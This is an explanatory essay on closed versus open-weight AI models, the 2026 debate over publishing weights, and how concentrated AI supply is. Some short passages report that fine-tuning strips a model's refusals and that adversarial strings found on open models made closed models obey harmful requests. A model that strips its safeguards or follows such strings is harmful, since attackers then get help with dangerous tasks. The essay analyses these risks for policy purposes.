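# Closed and open access to AI models, and dependence on a few providers for safety

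## What closed and open access are, and which safety tasks each leaves to the provider

Closed access to an AI model means its developer keeps the model on servers and lets people use it over the internet, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Open access means the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and run, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025.

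The company that runs a closed model decides which requests to refuse, who may examine the model and when to take it offline, so people who rely on the model for protection also rely on the company. Publishing a model gives others these powers, and nobody can then monitor or recall the copies. Critics of closed access object that it leaves many people's safety to a few companies, while critics of open access reply that publishing a model gives it to attackers as well as everyone else.

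In October 2023 the White House ordered a report on powerful models with widely available weights. During that review, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that people often disagreed because they had different priorities, such as research, national security, oversight or the balance of power in industry. The debate over open weights returned to the news in 2026, when scores of businesses publicly supported them.

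### What weights are

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model does well at its training task, which for a language model is usually to predict the next piece of text. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, describes weights as learned parameters that work with the model's architecture, its fixed plan of calculations, to turn an input into an output. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

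Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one costs almost nothing. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable hard drive, although running the model takes far more expensive equipment.

A provider is the organisation that runs a model for others and controls access to it, and it is often also the developer. Users send an input to the provider's server and get an output back, without getting access to the model's weights. Researchers call this black-box access. The provider can screen the request with a filter before running the model, screen the answer afterwards, and keep a record of both.

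A person who holds the weights can run the model on private hardware, which keeps sensitive data on site and requests hidden from the provider. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples to change how it behaves. They can also trace the model's internal activity as it answers, which is part of what researchers call white-box access. They can keep the copy indefinitely or pass it on. Developers have built more than 170,000 further models on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about the main website for sharing such models.

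Safeguards are the measures that developers and providers take against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse and banning accounts. Filters, monitoring and bans operate on the provider's server, so a person who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards that the developer built into them, and fine-tuning can undo much of that.

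### The range of access

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, sets out seven levels of access. Merging those that differ only in interface type or licence terms leaves five.

At the closed end, only the developer can use the model, as with Google's Flamingo. Outsiders have little idea how capable these models are. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that laboratories may have reached a given score with a private model well before any public model did.

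Hosted access is the kind most people know. The user works through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or a customer's software sends requests through a programming interface (API). The server can belong to a company other than the developer. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation, which includes its *Changelog*, has guides for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Customers of those services still cannot download the model's weights.

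Some providers also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the provider trains an adapted version of the model and keeps it on its own servers. The provider still decides what changes to allow and how long the adapted version stays available, even though the customer may seem to own it. OpenAI scheduled seventeen older models to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with the versions customers had fine-tuned from them, according to the trade blog Digital Matters (*OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23*, 2026).

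The largest change comes when the developer makes the weights downloadable, as Meta did with Llama 4. Users can then run the model themselves or pay one of several hosting companies to do it. The decision is also permanent, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but a determined person can usually find a copy elsewhere.

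A few developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, as the research institute Ai2 did with its language model Olmo. Researchers then inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have done this experiment with the finished weights alone.

Theft can also move a model along this range. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, as they could from a published one, and the developer would have had no chance to prepare the stolen model for release.

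### Why "open-weight" is not the same as "open source"

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) notes that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. The term means more in ordinary software, where people can use an open source program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it without asking permission, and can get the source code they need to do so.

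The Open Source Initiative carried these four freedoms over to AI in its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a developer must release three things:

- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer may withhold data it cannot legally share but must describe all of it, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier objects in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is in effect its source code, so a definition that lets developers keep the data secret makes no sense.

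Hardly any prominent model meets even the more lenient standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Many licences also fall short, such as Meta's Llama licences, which restrict what users may do. Such restrictions are hard to enforce once the files are public. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

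The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code and data, auditors cannot find out where a bias or flaw entered a model, and outsiders can contribute little beyond "superficial fine-tuning". It is right about auditing, because someone with only the weights can test what a model does but has to rely on the developer's account of what went into it. But it understates what fine-tuning can do, since fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's refusals. For most questions of control, then, the important distinction is whether people can download the weights. From here on, "open-weight model" means a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the data and code are public.

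### Four safety tasks

This choice affects four tasks: setting the safeguards, supplying the model and withdrawing it if necessary, testing and studying it to find out what it can do and how it fails, and using it for defence. Defensive uses include finding a flaw in one's own software before an attacker does. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for such flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

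| Safety task | Closed access | Open access (downloadable weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting safeguards | The provider sets them and can change them for every user at once. | The developer sets them before release. After that, anyone with a copy can add, weaken or remove them. |
| Supplying or withdrawing the model | The provider can cut off one customer or everyone, by choice or under a government's orders. | Hosting companies can stop serving the model and websites can delete the files, but nobody can recall existing copies. |
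| Testing and studying the model | Outsiders can send inputs and read outputs. Anything deeper needs the provider's consent. | Anyone with the hardware and skill can examine and alter the model, usually without seeing its training data. |
| Using the model for defence | Customers can do it if the provider accepts them and its safeguards allow the request. | Anyone who can run the model can do it. Attackers can use the same model. |

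Safeguard flaws are easier to fix in closed models. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the provider can install a fix on its servers, and every user gets it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch, and the flawed version stays in circulation. Users who fine-tune a model may also accidentally damage its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which harmless-looking changes did this and standard tests often missed the damage.

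The developer of an open-weight model can still take safety measures, but only before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, cut hacking data in the autumn of 2026 before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban accounts much as a closed provider does. However, a customer who objects to one host's rules can take the same model to another host or run it privately.

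"Anyone" in the right-hand column also needs some qualification. CSET noted that many organisations lack the computing power, data or expertise to make much use of open models. A small hospital, for example, may be allowed to run a trillion-parameter model but have no way of doing so.

### When reliance becomes dependence

Someone depends on a provider, in the sense that matters for safety, when their protection rests on the provider's decisions or reliability and they have no adequate substitute at hand. Relying on a provider is not a problem in itself, as most organisations rely on an electricity company. Three questions help to tell whether someone is dependent in the sense that matters for safety.

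Whether one model can substitute for another depends on the task. In results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading closed model, scored 75.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable 70.2. A programming team that lost access to Fable and switched to Kimi might hardly notice, while a laboratory might have no comparable replacement. Substitution also depends on what a model will agree to do, since a second closed model is of little use to a security team if it refuses the same requests as the first.

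Switching to an open model can be slow, because putting a model to work takes longer than downloading it. A company in the middle of a cyberattack can't wait two weeks for a substitute to be set up. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of respondents named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the complexity of deploying, hosting or scaling them. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. But half the developers already used both kinds, and changing models may be fairly simple for them. The choice of hardware can also cause delays. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and the technology press was unsure how easily other companies could run it at first, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

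A substitute model can fail for the same reason as the model it replaces. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault brings down several systems that were supposed to be independent. Buying a closed model through a second cloud company helps if the first company's servers break down, but probably not if the developer retires the model. Two closed models from different developers in the same country might both go offline under one government order. Open-weight models can also share a weakness, because many are built on other models and inherit their flaws. Most of the US open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report. A company that replaced a Chinese model with an American one might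 therefore end up with the same vulnerability.

Publishing weights can improve the answers to all three questions, but it does not guarantee a good answer to any of them.

### Who makes the leading models

At the start of December 2026, three US companies make the leading closed models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT-6.2) and Google (Gemini). Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368, on the index Raschka used to compare models over time.

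Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. Moonshot released the weights in early November so that others could run the model independently, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Other important open-weight developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, in China, and Mistral in France. In the United States, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab both publish weights, and Amazon took the lead among US open-weight developers on 1 December with the release of Ergo, which scored 323. Amazon also sells access to OpenAI's closed models through Bedrock, so a customer who switched between those models and Ergo could still be relying on Amazon's servers.

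## The argument that withholding weights concentrates control over safety, and the replies to it

Supporters of open weights often say that published models lower costs and speed up research. They also argue that if a few companies keep the leading models to themselves, everyone else has to trust those companies to keep the models safe. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft included this argument in an open letter to American policymakers, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Dozens of companies signed it at first, and it had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

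A week before the letter, Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The news unsettled investors and led policymakers in Washington to discuss action against Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The signatories did not mention China, but they asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

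### The argument in steps

Most of the letter is about the economy. Its argument about safety relies on some assumptions that the signatories left unstated. With those added, it goes as follows:

1. A developer that withholds a model's weights decides alone how the model behaves, who may use it and who may examine it.
2. Only a few developers can build leading models, so if they all withhold their weights, many people's safety rests on a few companies.
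3. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.
4. When a company that many people rely on fails, they all lose protection at once.
5. Outsiders who have the weights can find faults, fix them and build defences of their own.
6. The harm that people do with published weights is smaller than the harm that publication prevents.
7. Therefore, publishing the weights of leading models makes people safer.

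The claim that a developer decides alone is hard to dispute. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this "unilateral control" over what counts as acceptable behaviour. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed any request that set off one of the model's safeguards to an older, weaker model. It told users about the switch unless it suspected them of distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argued that the quick correction did not address the problem, which was "that they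 assumed the decision was theirs to make".

The signatories say that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A developer may not detect the failure either, for a reason the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave years earlier in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A company soon finds out if its model is less capable than it hoped, because the model does badly at its tasks, but it may not find out that the model is less safe than it hoped until something goes wrong. Bostrom argued that wishful thinking can therefore distort a company's view of safety more easily than its view of capability, and that outsiders can help to correct it.

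The claim that outsiders will find and fix faults is weaker for AI models than for open source software, which the signatories use as their example. Open source software runs most of the internet, and many programmers inspect and repair it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference. A programmer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually write a patch that removes it completely, and automatic updates then deliver it. A fault in a model may have no clean fix, because researchers do not understand the model's inner workings well enough to locate the cause. Users also have less reason to install a fix. A software patch normally protects the person who installs it, but a safety patch for a model often removes an ability that some users will want to keep.

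Access to weights helps researchers find faults, which is still useful. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This work revealed a shared weakness both to the companies and to anyone who wanted to exploit it.

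The conclusion also depends on the assumption that publishing weights prevents more harm than it causes, and the letter offers little support for this. Its signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. That is a reason to give defenders access, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone gets access.

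### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a reply on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which some people had accused it of wanting in order to protect its business. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted some of the letter's points and rejected others.

| Claim in the letter | Amodei's reply |
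|---|---|
| Open weights give more people access to the AI economy. | He agrees. |
| Open weights strengthen competition. | He agrees, "at least for some use cases". |
| Open weights give customers more control. | He agrees. |
| The law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general. | He agrees that targeted legal and commercial measures are right, and wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation. |
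| Open weights let more people develop safeguards. | He denies that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. |
| Open weights strengthen defence. | He denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biological weapons as his main worry. |
| A few closed providers become single points of failure. | He does not answer this directly. |

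Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its own army and security services. He proposes ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stopping the large distillation operations that help Chinese developers make up for having fewer chips.

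He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may not behave as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may well add to these risks, because the developer loses control of the model. But he sees no point in banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the attackers. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

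The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested. The signatories wrote that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models, and Amodei denied that open weights "necessarily" help. Both statements could be true. They disagree about how much harm people will do with published weights compared with how much they will prevent, and neither side offered measurements. Amodei said testing should settle the matter.

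Amodei's silence on single points of failure is a larger gap, partly because Anthropic is one of the companies the signatories had in mind. Even if he is right about dangerous capabilities, testing models for them before release would not help a hospital whose provider goes offline, or a security team whose provider refuses to help during an attack.

### Who gains from each position

How a company makes money can help predict its view of open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia sells more chips when people run more models, whoever developed them. Several other companies that signed the letter rent out computers or host open-weight models for customers. The signatories also ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which would suit companies that sell it.

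Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody can get without their consent. Both were preparing to go public when the letter appeared, and cheap open-weight alternatives could reduce their profit margins. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal.

The prediction does not always hold, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days even though most of their leading models are closed. Signing may have required little of them, because the letter asks policymakers to leave open models alone and to support them but does not ask any company to publish one. Nvidia launched an alliance for open models on the same day as Amodei's reply and said that the world needs closed models too.

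These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims against independent evidence, but they can't show whether the claims are true. A chip company may be right about single points of failure, and a closed developer may be right about biological weapons.

### How the argument developed

The argument predates the models it now concerns. When OpenAI began in 2015, its co-founder Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would hold all the power. Bostrom examined this idea in his 2017 paper. He used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, rather than weights in particular, but much of his reasoning also applies to weights.

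Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. However, he thought it would also make the race to build such systems closer, since everyone would be working from the same ideas. If making a new system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished, a developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by a less careful rival. Safety measures that make a system slower or less capable raise the same problem. Bostrom concluded that openness about source code and science might make advanced AI harder to control. He was much more positive about sharing safety methods, goals and plans, which outsiders could use to check a project without being able to copy it.

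By 2023 OpenAI said it had been wrong about openness. A 2024 Chatham House essay describes this turn across the industry and criticizes companies for usually presenting closed AI as the responsible kind. The essay treats concentration of power as a fundamental risk of AI in its own right, whereas Musk wanted to spread AI widely mainly to defend against its misuse.

Seger and colleagues found that whether publishing a model spreads control depends on what people want to control. They distinguish between developing AI, using it, sharing its profits and governing it. Publication helps most with development, because outsiders can adapt the model to their own needs. It helps least with governance, because downloading a model gives a person no say in what its developer builds next or what risks the developer takes while building it.

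Publishing the weights gives outsiders only limited control, even over development. Someone who downloads a leading open-weight model can change how it behaves but probably cannot afford to train its successor. Publication can also strengthen the company that releases the model, because it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend other ways to spread control over the most capable models, such as citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation. These could influence decisions that a copy of the weights cannot, but they would not give anyone a working model during an outage.

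Kapoor and colleagues took up the other half of the question, the harm that published weights do. They argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. A model that explains a dangerous virus adds little if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
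2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they did not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe. The researchers then tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, many such models run on a laptop, and a closed provider could have blocked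 the requests.

The finding on software flaws is now out of date. It relied partly on the fact that, as of early 2024, no attackers were known to have used open models to search for such flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit undiscovered flaws, and in June the Stimson Center expected an open model to match it within a year. The method is still useful because it also applies to closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since people can often get around the safeguards on a provider's server. But they say their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, so it can test only half of the assumption that publication prevents more harm than it causes.

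A later version of the argument treats the provider itself as a possible attacker. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally requires. It warns about leaders with sole access to the most capable systems, and about systems secretly trained to be loyal to one person. This strengthens the case against concentration, because a company's own safeguards do not protect against the people who run it. But it does not by itself justify publishing weights, since sharing access among several independent groups, as the paper recommends, would prevent sole access while still keeping the model from the public.

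Others object to holding back only the most capable models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, observes that companies seemed to have settled on publishing older or weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. If useful work comes to require the best models, everyone will have to rent them from a few firms, which the commentary calls "digital feudalism". The commentary accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but would restrict them only if there is confident evidence of harm. That puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, whereas Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risks thoroughly before publishing. Because publication is permanent, the case for assessing first is stronger when a mistake could kill many people than when it would lead to more spam.

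### Whether a few suppliers are easier to oversee

Some people see an advantage in having few suppliers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that oversight should focus heavily on the small number of companies able to train the leading models (GeekWire, 2023). A government can send inspectors to five companies but not to everyone who has downloaded a model's weights. If it wants models to refuse a new kind of request, each company can make the change for all its users at once. And if developers ever need to slow down together, five can reach an agreement more easily than fifty. Bostrom similarly argues that, for any technology in which attack takes far fewer resources than defence, the chance of avoiding disaster falls as the number of independent actors rises.

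The law professor Frank Pasquale describes this approach as accepting "digital gigantism" and regulating it, according to the Chatham House essay. Many societies already treat nuclear power in a similar way, with a few large operators under close inspection.

One objection is that large companies may influence the regulator. The essay notes that calls to license AI developers often come from the leading companies, and that licences could keep out smaller rivals. Seger and colleagues favour regulation but give a similar warning. They suggest that open source developers, academics and the public should help write the rules, so that the industry does not write them alone.

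Another argument is that whatever makes a company easy to regulate also makes it easy to coerce. In June 2026, the US government imposed controls that led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline. The Stimson Center pointed out that the controls followed a public clash over military use of Claude, and that governments could use safety measures to punish a company as well as to protect the public. Whether or not that happened here, a government that can have a dangerous model switched off by contacting one company can do the same to a useful model.

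Oversight of a few suppliers also works only if the regulator has authority over all of them. American regulators cannot inspect Moonshot's offices in Beijing. Amodei admits that his proposed tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too. Until it does, a rule for American companies could reduce the danger from their models but not from similarly capable models made elsewhere.

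Having few suppliers makes regulation easier where one competent government has authority over all of them. This helps that government control how models behave, but it does little for people who need a model to be available, because a well-regulated company can still have an outage.

### How much safety comes from having more suppliers

A simple calculation shows when extra providers help. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team can use any of five AI providers, and each has a probability of 0.1 of failing in a given year. Assume also that a provider that fails stays unavailable for the rest of the year.

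If the failures are independent, the probability that all five providers fail is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. Each provider keeps working with probability 0.9, so the probability that all five keep working is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and the probability that at least one fails is 0.41.

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose there is also a probability of 0.02 that a common-cause failure disables all five together. The probability of losing every provider is then

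0.02 + (0.98 × 0.00001) = 0.02001.

This is about 2,000 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of providers.

| Providers | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with a common cause | At least one fails, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.206 |
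| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.020 | 0.658 |

Adding a second provider cuts the risk of total failure by about three-quarters, but going from five to ten barely reduces it. The team would do better to look for a provider that the common cause cannot affect, perhaps one in another country or one whose model has a different origin. Halving the probability of the common cause would halve the risk of total failure.

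Open weights can add suppliers quickly, because many companies can host the same model. If a hundred companies host it, customers hardly need to worry about one going bankrupt, but a flaw in the model would affect all hundred. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk because so many relied on the same makers' processor designs. They expect open models to reduce the problem, since users can customise them to behave differently from one another. Bostrom was less hopeful, noting that AI systems made from slightly modified copies of one design might all share the same fault in how people control them. Customising a model may well leave a deep flaw in place. The number of separately developed models therefore matters more for protection against such flaws than the number of companies hosting them.

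In the table, the probability that at least one provider fails also rises with the number of providers, and for some dangers one failure is enough to cause harm. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer named two cases for public goods, which are benefits that a whole community shares. In a best-shot case, the community gets the largest amount that any one member provides. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, for example, one success may be enough for everyone. In a weakest-link case, the community gets the smallest amount that any one member provides. For example, a sea wall that neighbours build in sections protects a town only as well as its lowest section.

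Keeping a defensive tool available is a best-shot problem, because the security team needs only one working provider. Finding a fault in a model is also a best-shot problem, because one good researcher can discover it for everybody. In both cases, success is more likely when more people have the weights.

Keeping a dangerous ability away from attackers is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker whom four providers refuse needs only a fifth that agrees. Even adding closed providers can therefore increase the risk. Publishing weights increases it much more, because anyone with a copy can remove the refusals. If 1,000 people had copies and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the probability that at least one would do so is 0.63. Bostrom similarly worries that in a close race with enough developers near the front, at least one will probably go ahead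 without adequate safeguards.

Repairing a model involves both kinds of problem, because one researcher can find the fault but attackers can keep using every unrepaired copy. The July letter's comparison with software therefore works for finding faults but mostly fails for repairing them.

The leading models are general-purpose, so a developer that publishes one to help hospitals spot intruders in their networks gives everyone the model's other abilities too. Deciding whether to publish would be easier if each model did only one thing, because developers could then publish a model that detects intruders and withhold one that designs pathogens.

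## How few the suppliers are, with and without open weights

The case for publishing weights is based on the premise that a few companies supply most of the AI people rely on. This is true for American businesses, and became more so during 2026. But the figure people usually quote is out of date and comes from an investor in one of the companies it describes.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

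In September 2026, Hrant Kostanyan wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* that three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an American start-up that develops open-weight models, and his article recommends such models as a remedy.

The number comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), who wrote *2025*, the annual AI report of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025 they asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies what share of their company's AI work ran on each model. They gave larger users more weight and compared the results with published financial figures. They estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market by spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, although Kostanyan and the report also call the total a share of usage. The difference between spending and usage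 matters because open models can do a lot of work for little money.

By September 2026 the same three companies had 95% of spending, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Anthropic had risen to 55% and OpenAI to 31%, while Google had fallen to 9%.

Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, owns a stake in OpenAI, which came first in the firm's own survey. For that survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) questioned executives at 100 of the world's largest companies and estimated OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The firms' stakes may not have skewed the results, since Wang and colleagues left out coding start-ups, which use a great deal of AI, but they are a reason to be wary of either firm's ranking. The same three companies lead in both surveys.

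Payment records from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, give a third view. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share had grown quickly. It also reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get. Market shares by spending therefore mostly describe a small group of technology and finance companies, and are little guide to a hospital that pays for a few subscriptions, even if the hospital would find it harder to cope with an outage.

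### Computing a concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They take each company's market share as a percentage, square it and add up the squares. A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring makes large companies count for much more than small ones, so leaving out minor companies hardly affects the result.

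For American companies' spending on models in September 2026, the calculation is

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. For the market discussed here, that number is about 2.5.

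The same survey also covered spending on open-weight models alone. The shares appear in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on the survey.

| US companies' spending | Largest shares (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | 2,770 | 3.6 |
| All models, 2026 | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | 4,067 | 2.5 |
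| Open-weight models only, 2026 | Kimi 61, DeepSeek 15, GLM 11, Llama 7, Qwen 3 | 4,125 | 2.4 |

Suppliers too small to appear in the table would add at most 144 points to the first index, 25 to the second and 9 to the third.

Open-weight models accounted for 4% of all spending in 2026. Without them, if customers had divided that money among the closed providers in proportion to their existing shares, the index would have been about 4,410 instead of 4,067. By this measure, open weights made the market only slightly less concentrated.

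Open-weight models have a larger share of the market when it is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. They handled 19% of American companies' tokens, up from 11% a year earlier, but received 4% of spending. According to 岳, a million tokens cost about $0.13 on average from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one, which accounts for most of the gap. If the tokens in each group, open and closed, were divided among its companies in the same proportions as its spending, the index would be about 3,000, still far above 1,800. Both measures may miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers and pay no provider.

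Open models are ahead among software developers. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets customers use hundreds of models through one interface. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens, up from 31% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on the marketplace.

However, few companies use such marketplaces. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the share at 6.4% of businesses that buy AI. The businesses that use them seldom give up closed models. In June 2026, 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

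Neither spending nor token use directly measures dependence. A company might run four-fifths of its tokens through Kimi but depend on Anthropic's Claude for its hardest security work, which it could not easily move. A provider's large share of spending also does not prove that its customers are unable to switch. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three model families, so many of them could probably cope with an outage at one provider. Leaders also change. OpenAI had half of the enterprise market in 2023, and Google lost more than half of its share between the two Menlo surveys.

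### Why there are so few

Withholding a model's weights limits who can supply that model, but it doesn't explain why so few companies make competitive models. Spending on open-weight models is about as concentrated as spending across the whole market. If withholding weights were the main cause, one would expect spending on open-weight models to be much less concentrated. The comparison is rough, because Kimi's 61% share may partly reflect excitement about Kimi K3 in July 2026, and usage is more evenly spread than spending.

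Cost better explains why there are so few suppliers. 岳 reports Menlo's estimate that companies were spending on model development at an annual rate of $102.5 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity.

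In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, told the policy writer Dean Ball that Ai2 could train decent models with a budget of around $100 million but was falling behind the frontier. Both expected the leading companies' advantages in computing power, data and staff to build on one another. A company with the best model attracts more customers, spends their payments on more chips, and can use the model to help develop the next one.

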